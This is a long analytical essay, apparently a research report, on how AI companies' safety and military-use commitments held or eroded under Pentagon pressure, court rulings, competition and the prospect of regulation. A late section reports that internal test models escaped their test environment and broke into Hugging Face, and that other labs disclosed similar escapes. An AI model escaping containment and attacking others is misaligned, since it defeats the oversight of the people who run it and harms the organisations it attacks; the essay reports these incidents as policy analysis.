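The democratic argument also doesn't resolve Amodei's concern that AI makes possible some kinds of surveillance that the law does not yet forbid, and that "lawful" use would therefore include. A new law would be the better remedy because it would bind every supplier and every agency. Until Congress passes one, a supplier's terms may be the only limit, and Anthropic's terms could bind only its own customers.

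### Judge Lin's ruling

On 26 March the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* suspended the penalties Anthropic had challenged in that court. In August Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims, including those about free speech, due process and the limits of section 3252.

The First Amendment forbids the government from punishing people for what they say. Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the penalties would deter a person of ordinary firmness from speaking, and that its speech was a substantial reason for the penalties. Lin found the clearest evidence in the department's explanation, a four-page memorandum by Michael. It was dated 2 March, after Hegseth had announced the decision. Michael wrote that the risk had grown as Anthropic behaved in "an increasingly hostile manner through the press". Hegseth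 had also attacked the company's "sanctimonious rhetoric".

The government then had to prove that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused without speaking out. It failed, partly because its own lawyers said the department feared that Anthropic might secretly alter a model whatever the contract allowed. Lin concluded that accepting the department's terms would therefore not have removed the supposed danger. Yet Hegseth had told Anthropic on 24 February that it could avoid the designation by accepting those terms, so the danger is a poor explanation for his threat.

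The due process ruling concerned the lack of any warning to Anthropic about the case against it. The company knew that the department disliked its terms, but it had no chance to answer the claim that it was a security risk. This mattered because the claim was mistaken. Michael warned in his memorandum that Anthropic could disable or change Claude during an operation, but undisputed evidence showed that the company cannot reach a model once the military has installed it, and that the department tests each new model first. The government later dropped this claim and argued instead that a future version might contain hidden flaws. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model.

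Lin found that the department had also broken section 3252. She read the law as covering covert sabotage by an adversary, not a supplier's open insistence on a contract term. The department had recorded no discussion of milder measures, such as ending its use of Claude. Its rules required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael supplied it instead, while he was negotiating with Anthropic.

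Lin distinguished between the government acting as a customer and acting as a ruler. As a customer, the department may choose any AI vendor, and her order does not stop it from lawfully ending its contracts with Anthropic. Courts also give the government more freedom to respond to a contractor's speech when it is managing its own contracts. But it went beyond managing its own contracts when it told private companies to stay away from Anthropic. Lin thought officials wanted to make a public example of the company, which would deter others.

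She did not accept all of Anthropic's arguments. She found that the company had not shown that Trump's order exceeded the president's constitutional powers, and that some of its claims against individual agencies also failed.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result on 25 September, upholding the section 4713 designation by two votes to one. Katsas wrote that the department had "ample support" for seeing a risk, because Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude that had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The dispute over the military operation had also left the department unsure whether Claude would work when needed. The majority held that "it is the President and the Secretary of War" who must weigh such risks (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

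The majority found it sufficient for due process that the department promptly told Anthropic about the exclusion and then let it respond. On free speech, it disagreed with Lin about what had caused the penalties. The majority reasoned, as quoted in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), that Anthropic had called for limits on AI since its founding and the department had still given it a large contract. The department also kept negotiating after Amodei published a long essay on the dangers of AI weapons in January 2026. It penalized Anthropic only after the company refused the contract term.

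Timing can't settle this disagreement, because Amodei's statement of 26 February was both the refusal and a public criticism. The majority's history is good evidence that advocacy alone would not have led to the penalties. But it doesn't explain why Michael cited the company's conduct in the press, or why the government went so far beyond ending a contract. Most plausibly, the refusal led the government to act and the publicity made its response harsher. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei told staff that the department also disliked Anthropic for supporting AI regulation and for not supporting Trump.

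The courts may also have differed partly because section 3252 requires "an adversary", while section 4713 requires only "any person". But the third judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissented because she found that even section 4713 did not authorise the exclusion. At the hearing in May she had called the department's actions "spectacular overreach" (Whitford 2026, *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or ‘spectacular overreach’*). Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind.

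On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The court had not announced a decision by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would grant the request. Morse based the prediction on three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed rulings that had favoured the executive. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's mid-November case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, lists the case as ongoing and mentions no settlement.

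Even if the September ruling stands, Hegseth's ultimatum was coercion. The ruling covers Anthropic's exclusion from the department's own supply chain, but Hegseth had threatened to cut the company off from everyone affiliated with the department. The government concedes that no statute supports the ban on contractors that followed. The ruling matters more for the next company, because a future secretary could threaten the narrower exclusion over a contract term and have a precedent for it.

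### What the threat achieved

The threat harmed Anthropic's business. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company with concerns about doing business with it. One partner, whose contract with Anthropic was worth millions of dollars a year, switched to a rival's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the full penalties would cut its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients by 50% to 100%, and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Anthropic had an interest in a high estimate, but the government offered no evidence against the estimate.

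The government pointed out that Anthropic's revenue had kept growing in the spring. Lin gave this little weight because her injunction had already suspended the penalties challenged in her court. But the section 4713 designation stayed in force, because the D.C. Circuit had refused in April to suspend it, calling the financial risk "relatively contained". The growth therefore suggests that Anthropic could survive exclusion from the military's supply chain, though it doesn't show whether the company could have survived a lasting ban on dealing with any military contractor.

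The effect on speech is harder to measure. Thirty-eight employees of major AI companies told the court that the penalties would chill professional debate about the technology, and trade associations wrote that their members feared similar treatment. The government did not dispute that the penalties were severe enough to deter an ordinary person from speaking. But that legal test concerns the likely effect. Lin's order does not identify anyone who stopped speaking, and Amodei continued to speak publicly.

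The threat failed to change Anthropic's commitments. The company made all its known concessions during the bargaining, when it stood to gain a wider role in the military, and it kept both remaining limits after the threat. This doesn't show that offers generally work better than threats, because the threat targeted limits that were harder to give up. Anthropic had presumably already dropped the restrictions it cared about least, and it said that dropping the last two would betray its founding purpose.

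Anthropic was also unusually able to resist. The contract was a tiny part of its revenue, and a court suspended the broadest penalties within four weeks. The government also still wanted Anthropic's products. In April, senior White House officials discussed working with the company on its new model, Mythos, and news outlets reported that the National Security Agency and NASA were starting to use it. A smaller company that depended on defence contracts might have signed before the deadline.

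Competition helped the department but did not make Anthropic yield. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the ban. The threat has also affected companies that the department never threatened. After the September ruling, *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, a Law360 article by lawyers, suggested that contractors consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, including for work that the designation doesn't cover.

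## Limits on military use that were loosened without a threat

Between January 2024 and February 2025, OpenAI, Meta and Google all loosened their restrictions on military work, and no official is known to have threatened any of them. The prospect of military contracts may have induced them to do so, or they may have feared losing the market to rivals. Their leaders may have changed their political convictions about working with the armed forces. The companies may also have acted because they expected a threat, which would be anticipated coercion.

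### OpenAI's ban on "military and warfare"

Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy banned activity with a high risk of physical harm, including "weapons development" and "military and warfare". The new version prohibited customers from harming themselves or others, with developing or using weapons as an example, but no longer mentioned the military. OpenAI did not announce the change, which became widely known through The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024).

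A spokesperson first told the outlet that OpenAI wanted principles that were easy to remember and apply. In a later email, the company added that it wanted to pursue some national security work, such as cybersecurity tools for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. In a statement quoted by Verdict, OpenAI said it was already working with DARPA and that the old policy had left it unclear whether such work was allowed.

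The DARPA explanation is more informative because it identifies a project that the old wording obstructed. But OpenAI could have solved that problem with an exception for defensive cybersecurity. Instead it removed the whole ban, which opened a much larger market. Palazzolo's *ChatGPT Coming To an Army Near You* gave analyzing data and writing software as examples of what the military could now do with OpenAI's models.

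In July 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI each signed a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) draws on more than 400 pages of the paperwork, which Biddle obtained through a lawsuit. The companies agreed to build prototypes for purposes ranging from logistics to "warfighting". OpenAI's contract came 18 months after its policy change, so it does not show that a particular offer prompted the change. An inducement is still the best explanation, because OpenAI said it wanted military work. Competition explains less, because OpenAI changed its policy ten months before Meta and Anthropic sought the same customers.

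### Meta's exception for the United States

Meta lets anyone download its Llama models for free, under terms that forbid military, warfare and espionage uses. On 4 November 2024 it announced an exception for US defence and national security agencies and 14 partner companies, including the arms makers Lockheed Martin and Anduril. Mobile World Live noted that the general ban was still in Meta's terms.

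Meta's president of global affairs gave the reasons in *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* (Clegg, 2024). He argued that the world would probably settle on one open standard for AI models, and that it should be American, not Chinese. Some of the uses he described were mundane, such as summarising aircraft maintenance documents. But Scale AI, one of the partners, was adapting Llama to help plan operations and identify adversaries' vulnerabilities, uses that are hard to distinguish from the military use that the terms forbade.

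Contract money is a weak explanation for Meta's decision, because Meta gives Llama away and was not among the four companies that won the July 2025 contracts. Meyer (2024), in *Meta's military push is as much about the battle for open-source AI*, connected the decision to the dispute over open models. A government whose agencies depend on Llama has less reason to restrict such models. Competition to set the standard therefore explains the decision best. Clegg's patriotic argument may have been sincere, but it suited Meta's business so well that outsiders can't tell whether patriotism or business interest motivated the decision. Meta is unlikely to have acted in anticipation of coercion, since it made the announcement the day before a presidential election and didn't know which administration it would face.

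Anthropic also began offering Claude to US intelligence and defence agencies that month, according to *Big AI Pursues Military Contracts*. Like Meta, it worked through government contractors.

### Google's pledge on weapons and surveillance

Google's pledge began with employee protests in 2018 against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. EPIC's *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025) recounts that Google let the contract lapse and made commitments on weapons and surveillance. In principles published that June, Google promised not to design or deploy weapons, or technologies for surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". It kept other military work, including cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue.

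On 4 February 2025, Google removed these promises. The announcement, *Responsible AI*, committed the company to weighing whether the benefits of specific work "substantially outweigh potential risks", and to staying consistent with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. Google had used a similar balancing test in 2018, but the promises it removed had also ruled out weapons whatever the benefits.

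Google said that AI had become a general-purpose technology, that governments and standards bodies had since published their own frameworks, and that democracies should lead in a "global competition" over AI. This is a better argument for dropping the ban on weapons than for dropping the promise about surveillance. A democracy competing with China might need AI weapons, but it is harder to see why it would need surveillance that breaks international norms.

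Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) noted that the change came weeks after Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, attended President Trump's inauguration. The new administration may have affected the timing, but there is no public evidence that an official asked for the change. Three of Google's rivals had already opened their models to defence agencies when Google made the change, and five months later Google won a contract with the same maximum value as OpenAI's and Anthropic's. Competition for contracts is the most likely explanation, though the evidence would look much the same if Google had sincerely changed its mind.

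### OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon

By early 2026, the Pentagon was demanding that all four of its main AI suppliers allow "all lawful uses". OpenAI, Google and xAI had already lifted their ordinary safeguards for the Pentagon's unclassified work, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026). They were still negotiating over classified work when the Pentagon threatened to cut off Anthropic.

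OpenAI announced its classified agreement on 27 February, hours after the government punished Anthropic. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (OpenAI, 2026) lists three uses the company would not allow: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. Yet the contract permits "all lawful purposes". OpenAI planned to enforce its limits by running the models only on cloud servers, keeping control of its own safety software, and having staff with security clearances oversee the work.

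Many users and employees were angry. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had supported Anthropic's position earlier that week. *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal* (Kahn, 2026) reported that some users campaigned for a ChatGPT boycott and that Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's App Store. Leo Gao, an alignment researcher at OpenAI, called the extra restrictions "window dressing".

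Public pressure led OpenAI to tighten the agreement within three days, on 2 March. The new text forbids the department to "intentionally" use the system to spy on Americans inside the United States, including by tracking them with personal data bought from companies. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement. Altman conceded that the original deal had "looked opportunistic and sloppy", in a message quoted by Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

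Altman said OpenAI had moved quickly to calm the conflict between the Pentagon and the AI industry. OpenAI asked the department to offer all laboratories the same terms and opposed the penalties on Anthropic. Both actions are consistent with the stated motive, but OpenAI also gained a market that its main rival had just lost.

Four days before the deal, a source had described the two sides as "not close". Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026) reported that the department had contacted OpenAI "with a new sense of urgency" because it might need to replace Claude. An inducement can explain the sudden agreement, since the department now had more reason to accept OpenAI's conditions. OpenAI may also have agreed because it anticipated coercion. Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) reported an acknowledgement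 that the fight with Anthropic was useful for setting the tone of talks with the other three companies.

However, OpenAI won control over its safety software, which suggests it was still bargaining. The contract was probably attractive enough by itself. Fear may have added to the hurry, though only internal messages from that week could show how much.

### Are OpenAI's limits the same as Anthropic's?

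Jeremy Lewin, a State Department official, said that OpenAI and xAI accepted a "compromise that Anthropic was offered, and rejected" (quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department*). OpenAI claims that its agreement has more safeguards than Anthropic's original contract. Both claims could be true, because the companies protect their limits in different ways.

Anthropic wanted to forbid two uses even where they were lawful, while OpenAI tied its limits to existing law and policy. For example, OpenAI's contract bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". If no law or policy requires human control over a weapon, the clause does not apply.

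OpenAI says the contract refers to current laws and policies, so later changes cannot loosen it. Charles Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI wrote on X that the published wording does not permanently hold the department to its current weapons policy. He thought the surveillance terms seemed to bind the department to current interpretations of existing law, but added that nobody could judge the protections without the full contract, which remains unpublished.

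Tillipman (2026), in *Military AI Policy by Contract*, argues that the word "intentionally" could also exclude from the surveillance clause any information about Americans that the system produces as a by-product. Suppose an analyst asks the system to find a foreign spy's contacts in purchased phone-location data, and it maps the movements of 10,000 Americans in the process. The department could say that it intended to watch only the spy. It would also be the first to interpret the clause, and any remedy for OpenAI might arrive months or years later.

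OpenAI's technical controls are its strongest protection, because they could block a request before harm occurs. Katrina Mulligan, its head of national security partnerships, argued that usage policies alone guarantee nothing. OpenAI has a good case on this point. Mowshowitz says in *A Tale of Three Contracts* that Anthropic's military models have filters that could refuse requests, but the undisputed facts in the Northern District of California's August ruling describe a monitor that can't intervene and whose results Anthropic can't see.

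The cloud-only rule is less complete. OpenAI reasons that the rule prevents fully autonomous weapons because they would have to carry the model on board. But a model in a data centre could still choose targets for a drone with a working connection, and OpenAI would have to rely on its filters and staff to prevent that.

It is also unclear what happens if OpenAI's software blocks a lawful request. Tillipman notes that Hegseth, in a January memorandum, told the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints" that might limit lawful military work, which could cover technical limits as well as written ones. The department also proposed contract language asking OpenAI for a model with "minimal refusal rates". *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the clause appears in an updated contract. A separate document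 signed on 6 February indicates that OpenAI accepted that version. OpenAI says the text was a draft and that it rejected the clause. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation hours later.

OpenAI's written limits are therefore weaker than Anthropic's, though they may restrict the military more in practice as long as the department lets OpenAI run its own controls. They are also much looser than in January 2024, when OpenAI's spokesperson said that nobody, including the military, could use its technology to develop or use weapons. The published part of the 2026 contract contains no such ban.

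### What xAI and Google accepted

xAI had told the Pentagon by 19 February that it accepted "all lawful use" at every level of classification, and signed its agreement by the 23rd. Its founder, Elon Musk, had mocked rivals' approach to safety as "woke", so conviction may explain the decision as well as the contract does. It may not be a case of erosion, since xAI is not known to have promised to stay out of military work.

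Google followed in April with a classified agreement that permits "any lawful government purpose". According to Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal*, the contract states that the models should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control", but gives Google no veto. Google must also adjust its safety settings at the government's request, which makes its terms more permissive than OpenAI's (Axios, *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal*, 2026). Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, called the limits "aspirational language with no legal restrictions".

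| | Domestic surveillance | Autonomous weapons | Technical control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's two limits | No mass surveillance of Americans, even if lawful | No lethal autonomous warfare, even if lawful | None once the military has the model |
| OpenAI, as amended | No intentional surveillance of Americans, "consistent with applicable laws" | Banned where law or policy requires human control | OpenAI runs its own safeguards |
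| Google, as reported | Should not be used for mass surveillance | Should not be used without "appropriate" human oversight | Google adjusts its settings on request |
| xAI | Any lawful use | Any lawful use | Some agreed safety mechanisms, according to Lewin |

More than 560 Google employees asked Pichai in a letter to refuse a classified AI deal with the Pentagon. The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon* reported that news of the deal came hours later. A staff revolt ended Google's work on Maven in 2018, but the letter did not stop this deal. Employees may still have some influence over narrower projects. In February, Google left a $100 million contest to develop drone swarms after an internal ethics review, according to The Next Web.

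Google's talks with the Pentagon began before the government punished Anthropic, and on 23 February the New York Times described Google as "close" to a deal. An inducement and competition with OpenAI and xAI are enough to explain the agreement. Google had also seen the government punish Anthropic for refusing, but a court suspended the broadest penalties a month before Google signed, which makes fear a weaker explanation.

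### Why rivals' terms matter to a threat

A customer can credibly threaten to replace a supplier only if another supplier will accept its terms. Suppose a defence ministry values Tern's AI model at 10 if it can use the model for interrogations, but only at 7 if Tern bans that use. Petrel's model is worse but has no ban, and the ministry values it at 8. If switching costs 3, the ministry would get 5 by leaving Tern, less than the 7 it gets now, so Tern can ignore a threat to leave. If Petrel's model is already installed and switching costs only 0.5, the ministry would get 7.5, so Tern should take the threat seriously.

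If Petrel adopts the same ban, the value of its model falls to 5. The ministry then gains nothing by leaving Tern, even if switching is free, so each company's limit helps protect the other's.

Hegseth used this kind of leverage on 24 February when he said the department had "many other vendors to choose from". This was true of unclassified work, but he was overstating his alternatives, at least for the most sensitive tasks. Claude had been the only model in the classified systems, and xAI had only just signed. Engadget's *The US military will reportedly use Elon Musk's Grok AI* reported that officials considered xAI's model less advanced and less reliable than Claude. Another official had admitted that the other companies were "just behind" in specialised government work.

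OpenAI's agreement three days later made his remark much more accurate. OpenAI opposed the penalties on Anthropic, but by signing it also reduced what the government would lose by imposing them. A competitor could weaken OpenAI's own safeguards in the same way. Altman told employees he hoped the quality of OpenAI's models would lead the government to tolerate the safeguards, but he expected that at least one competitor, probably xAI, would tell the Pentagon "We'll do whatever you want" (quoted by Tillipman).

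The government may instead try to compel a supplier it can't replace. Hegseth's other threat, to use the Defense Production Act, suited that situation. Tillipman also cites a Washington Post report that the administration would use "government powers" to keep Claude if Anthropic tried to withdraw it before a replacement was ready. Having few substitutes protects a company from being dropped, but it doesn't guarantee that the company can keep its limits.

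The Pentagon has since reduced its dependence on any one company, so the next supplier to insist on a limit will be easier to replace than Anthropic was. The Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said after the Google deal that reducing this dependence was a priority, according to Tom's Hardware. The September appeals court decision left Anthropic shut out of military contracts while all three rivals had classified agreements (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

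### Anthropic's two decisions compared

In February 2026 Anthropic gave up its pause commitment, which no official had attacked, and kept two military limits that the defence secretary had attacked. The pause commitment and the military limits differed in many other ways, so this does not show that competition is stronger than coercion.

| | Pause commitment | Limits on military use |
|---|---|---|
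| What keeping it required | Possibly stopping for years to build security that nobody yet had | Refusing new contract terms |
| When the cost would come | Later, if a model crossed a threshold | Within days |
| Revenue at stake | Potentially much of the business, if rivals overtook it | About 1% from the contract, but billions of dollars under the full penalties |
| Publicity | Anthropic chose the date and presented its own explanation | A public standoff with a deadline |
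| Wording | Depended on uncertain tests and on what counted as adequate protection | Two named uses, with some disputed edges |

The most important difference between the military limits and the pause commitment is probably how much Anthropic had to give up to keep them. It could keep the military limits by doing nothing, but the pause commitment might have required it to stop its main work. The government's penalties reduced this difference by making the military limits harder to keep, but Anthropic could challenge the penalties in court, whereas it had no grounds to sue its rivals for training new models.

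Publicity also made the military limits harder to abandon. If Anthropic had signed at the deadline, the public would have known it had given in. Its refusal brought it new users and praise from employees across the industry, which partly offset the lost business. Withdrawing the pause commitment also drew criticism, but Anthropic could present that change as part of a long redesign.

Precise wording helped for a similar reason. A reader could check whether a new contract still banned mass surveillance of Americans, though officials complained that the term had a large grey area. By contrast, nobody outside Anthropic could easily tell whether a model had become dangerous enough to require a pause. The military limits were also easier to defend because they were narrow. They did not stop the military from using Claude to propose targets in Iran, which the Washington Post reported it was doing.

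Anthropic's main argument for giving up the pause commitment was that stopping alone achieves little while rivals carry on. That argument also applies to military limits, since the Pentagon could turn to xAI for what Anthropic refused to provide, but Anthropic kept those limits. A company may reasonably refuse to let its own product be used to spy on citizens even if a rival's product will be used instead, whereas a pause is worthwhile mainly if it makes the world safer. Even so, the existence of less careful rivals did not always decide whether Anthropic kept a commitment.

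## How law and the expectation of law hold commitments in place

A company may keep a burdensome commitment because it expects lawmakers to impose something worse if it doesn't. If so, the commitment should weaken once a law looks unlikely.

### How restraint heads off a law

*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) makes the economic argument in a study of pollution. The people who would benefit from a law have to organise and lobby for it, which is expensive. If companies voluntarily clean up enough, the added benefit of a law no longer justifies that expense.

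Suppose a strict law would be worth 10 to the public, and a campaign for it would cost the public 3 and be certain to succeed. If companies already provide protection worth v voluntarily, the law adds only 10 − v, so they must provide at least 7 to prevent the campaign. If the campaign has only a 50% chance of success, its expected gain is half of 10 − v, and protection worth 4 is enough. At 30%, the companies don't have to provide any. Voluntary restraint can therefore disappear while a law is still quite possible.

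Maxwell and colleagues found that companies released fewer toxic chemicals when the threat of regulation grew. They measured the threat by membership in conservation groups, which makes the result harder to interpret, because more members may also mean more customers and employees who dislike pollution. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* tested whether voluntary programmes reduce support for regulation. In its experiments, fairly modest programmes made voters, activists and government officials less eager for strict environmental laws, especially when every company in an industry took part.

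The argument depends on conditions that AI companies may not meet. Each company benefits if no law is passed, even if it did nothing to prevent one, so each is tempted to leave the restraint to others. The public also has to be able to see the restraint and expect it to last. A factory that has bought cleaner machinery will probably keep using it, but an AI company can withdraw a promise to pause without giving up anything it has built.

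### Washington's change of course

The White House announced the first joint pledges in July 2023, along with plans for an executive order and bipartisan legislation (AGORA, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023). According to the White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies intended to keep the pledges until regulations on "substantially the same issues" came into force. Congress has passed no such law, so the pledges should still apply by their own terms.

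President Biden signed the order that October, requiring developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025. That September, the White House's *President Trump, Tech Leaders Unite to Power American AI Dominance* (2025) celebrated a dinner for technology executives and published their tributes to the administration.

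| Date | What governments did | What companies did |
|---|---|---|
| July to December 2023 | The White House planned legislation, and Biden signed his order | Anthropic and OpenAI published their first frameworks |
| January 2024 | Biden's order remained in force | OpenAI dropped its ban on military use |
| September and October 2024 | California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a strict AI safety bill | Anthropic loosened its framework about two weeks later |
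| January to May 2025 | Trump revoked Biden's order | Google dropped its weapons pledge, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion, and Anthropic narrowed its promise on insiders |
| July to September 2025 | Trump published a plan for AI dominance, while the EU and California adopted new rules | Google DeepMind removed the "2x" from its threshold |
| February 2026 | Congress had still passed no general AI safety law | Anthropic withdrew its pause commitment |

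Most of the loosening came after the prospects for a federal law had worsened, as the theory predicts. But companies can only loosen promises they have already made, so the revisions would have followed the frameworks whatever the cause. OpenAI opened its models to the military less than three months after Biden signed his order, when regulation still looked likely. Anthropic released a long revision in October 2024, two weeks after the veto, so it almost certainly began writing it before the veto.

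While the US federal government retreated from regulating AI, the EU and California adopted rules that apply to the same companies. The fading threat of federal regulation can explain Anthropic's withdrawal of its pause commitment only if the company had been hoping for a law that would make its rivals pause too. California's law doesn't do that, because it lets each company decide whether to promise a pause.

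### Promises as drafts of a law

Evan Hubinger and Holden Karnofsky, both of Anthropic, have described a similar hope that the safety frameworks would lead to regulation and serve as drafts of it.

A company might make safety commitments to prevent a law, or to provide a model for one. In either case, it will be tempted to loosen them if no law comes, because it no longer needs them to prevent one or because its competitors don't have to follow the same rules. If a law becomes likely, only a company that meant its commitments as a model should want it to pass. Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53 in 2025, and OpenAI opposed it. This supports Hubinger's and Karnofsky's account of Anthropic only slightly, because the company was already doing much of what the law would require.

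Karnofsky's account also makes the cause hard to date, because he denied that any new disappointment with governments had prompted the rewrite. Staff were already discussing the rewrite in January 2025, the month Trump took office, but the timing may be a coincidence if hope in governments had faded over several years.

### What the law requires when a framework changes

SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework. The law lists subjects the framework must cover but lets developers choose the thresholds and safeguards. Developers must publish and justify any "material modification" within thirty days, but Zhu points out that the law doesn't define the term.

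The EU's Code of Practice is voluntary, but signing it is a recognised way for developers of general-purpose models to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must keep a safety framework and send each update to the AI Office, the European Commission's regulator for these models. Meta refused to sign in July 2025.

Under both sets of rules, a company may weaken its own framework and need not list every commitment it has changed. Zhu argues that companies should have to publish such a list. Anthropic already publishes marked-up comparisons of its policy, and the comparison of versions 3.0 and 3.1 shows all five material changes. A reader who relied on the company's written summaries would have missed two of them, by Zhu's strict standard.

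Other revisions are harder to follow. Zhu found nine files that companies had replaced with altered text under the same web address or version number. Anthropic wrote a separate compliance document to satisfy such laws. It lists the changes across four versions, but the company has taken down the first three, so readers can't check the list against them.

### Do enforceable promises become vaguer?

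If the law punishes a company for breaking its own framework, the company has a reason to promise less. For example, promising to keep a model's dishonesty "acceptably low" is legally safer than promising to keep its score on a dishonesty test below 50%. A prosecutor could easily prove that the company missed the 50% target, whereas without the law missing it would only cause some embarrassment.

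xAI's behaviour fits this prediction. It replaced its 50% limit, which it had already broken, with general wording six months after SB 53 took effect. But the broken limit was embarrassing with or without a law. If the change was material, xAI may also have owed the public a justification, and Zhu found no account of it.

Much of the vagueness predates the law. OpenAI's April 2025 revision, which mostly weakened its commitments, came five months before the governor signed SB 53. Google DeepMind removed its "2x" about a week before the signing, although the legislature had already passed the bill.

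The fines are also small. *急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, gives OpenAI's revenue for the second quarter of 2026 as $6.7 billion. At that rate, OpenAI takes in $1 million, the maximum fine, in about twenty minutes. The legal fees and bad publicity from an investigation would hurt it more, so the law may still discourage precise promises, but probably not much.

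Companies can also avoid the problem by separating what the law requires from their more ambitious promises in different documents, as OpenAI and Anthropic have done. This could preserve promises that a company would otherwise delete on its lawyers' advice, but it leaves the most ambitious promises with the least legal force. A law that itself set minimum safeguards would reduce the incentive to be vague, because a company could not escape the minimum by promising less.

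### The break-in and the August pause

In July 2026 two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days. OpenAI revealed its incident voluntarily. The incident fell outside SB 53's disclosure and enforcement rules, according to *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026).

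OpenAI then came under pressure from several directions. Its president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions about the incident, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). The head of Hugging Face, Clement Delangue, asked for details of the attack and $100 million worth of computing power to build cyber defences (ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*). On 4 August a White House meeting between officials and the leading companies produced a voluntary framework for government review of new models. The government kept the text private, which annoyed smaller laboratories (Nolan (2026), *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*). By 10 August members of Congress were working on an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to an article on the website of one of them, Rep. Lieu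 (*OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026)).

Eight days later OpenAI disclosed its two-week pause in reinforcement learning. This was only partly a pause under the company's own safety framework, although some accounts treat it as one. OpenAI gave two reasons: the break-in and early evidence that Astra might have reached the Critical threshold for hacking. The framework required stronger safeguards for Astra, but the pause covered the latest models OpenAI meant to release, and the company used the time to secure its research environments, where the break-in had begun. OpenAI didn't say whether either reason alone would have been enough.

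The framework also didn't give early warning. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reported that safety experts had already concluded from the attack that OpenAI's models were at the Critical level. OpenAI first acknowledged on 7 August that Astra might be at that level.

刘 describes online commenters who asked what evidence outsiders could see that OpenAI's new safeguards worked. Some suspected that the pause was marketing, or an excuse for a training run that had gone badly. Nobody outside the company can rule this out, but it was a bad time for a publicity exercise. Investors were already disappointed that OpenAI was growing more slowly than Anthropic, and OpenAI's quarterly operating loss had risen from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion. OpenAI also disclosed the pause only after some of the work had resumed, and a company that mainly wanted credit would probably have announced it at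 the start.

### OpenAI asks for stricter law

On 21 August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had once opposed. It wanted the law to cover models still in training or testing, and to make developers monitor them for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. That conduct closely matches what OpenAI's models had just done to Hugging Face. In September, a week after releasing Astra, the company called for binding national rules (Euronews' *OpenAI makes U-turn and calls for binding national AI safety rules* (2026)).

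OpenAI may have concluded from the break-in that the law had a dangerous gap, but the request also suited its business. It had already decided to pay for heavy monitoring, and a law would impose a similar cost on rivals that had not. In the game with Tern and Petrel, such a law is a penalty for dropping the promise, and it makes a careful company less afraid of being the only one to keep it.

If OpenAI had wanted only to avoid regulation, it would more likely have offered another voluntary promise. But by August a new law was becoming more likely whatever OpenAI did, which would have given the company good reason to help write it.

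### The endorsements of 12 September

Dario Amodei began the day by publishing a 3,800-word essay on slowing the development of the most powerful models. Elon Musk, who had not joined earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote that "Dario is right". Sam Altman agreed, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the direction but left the details open.

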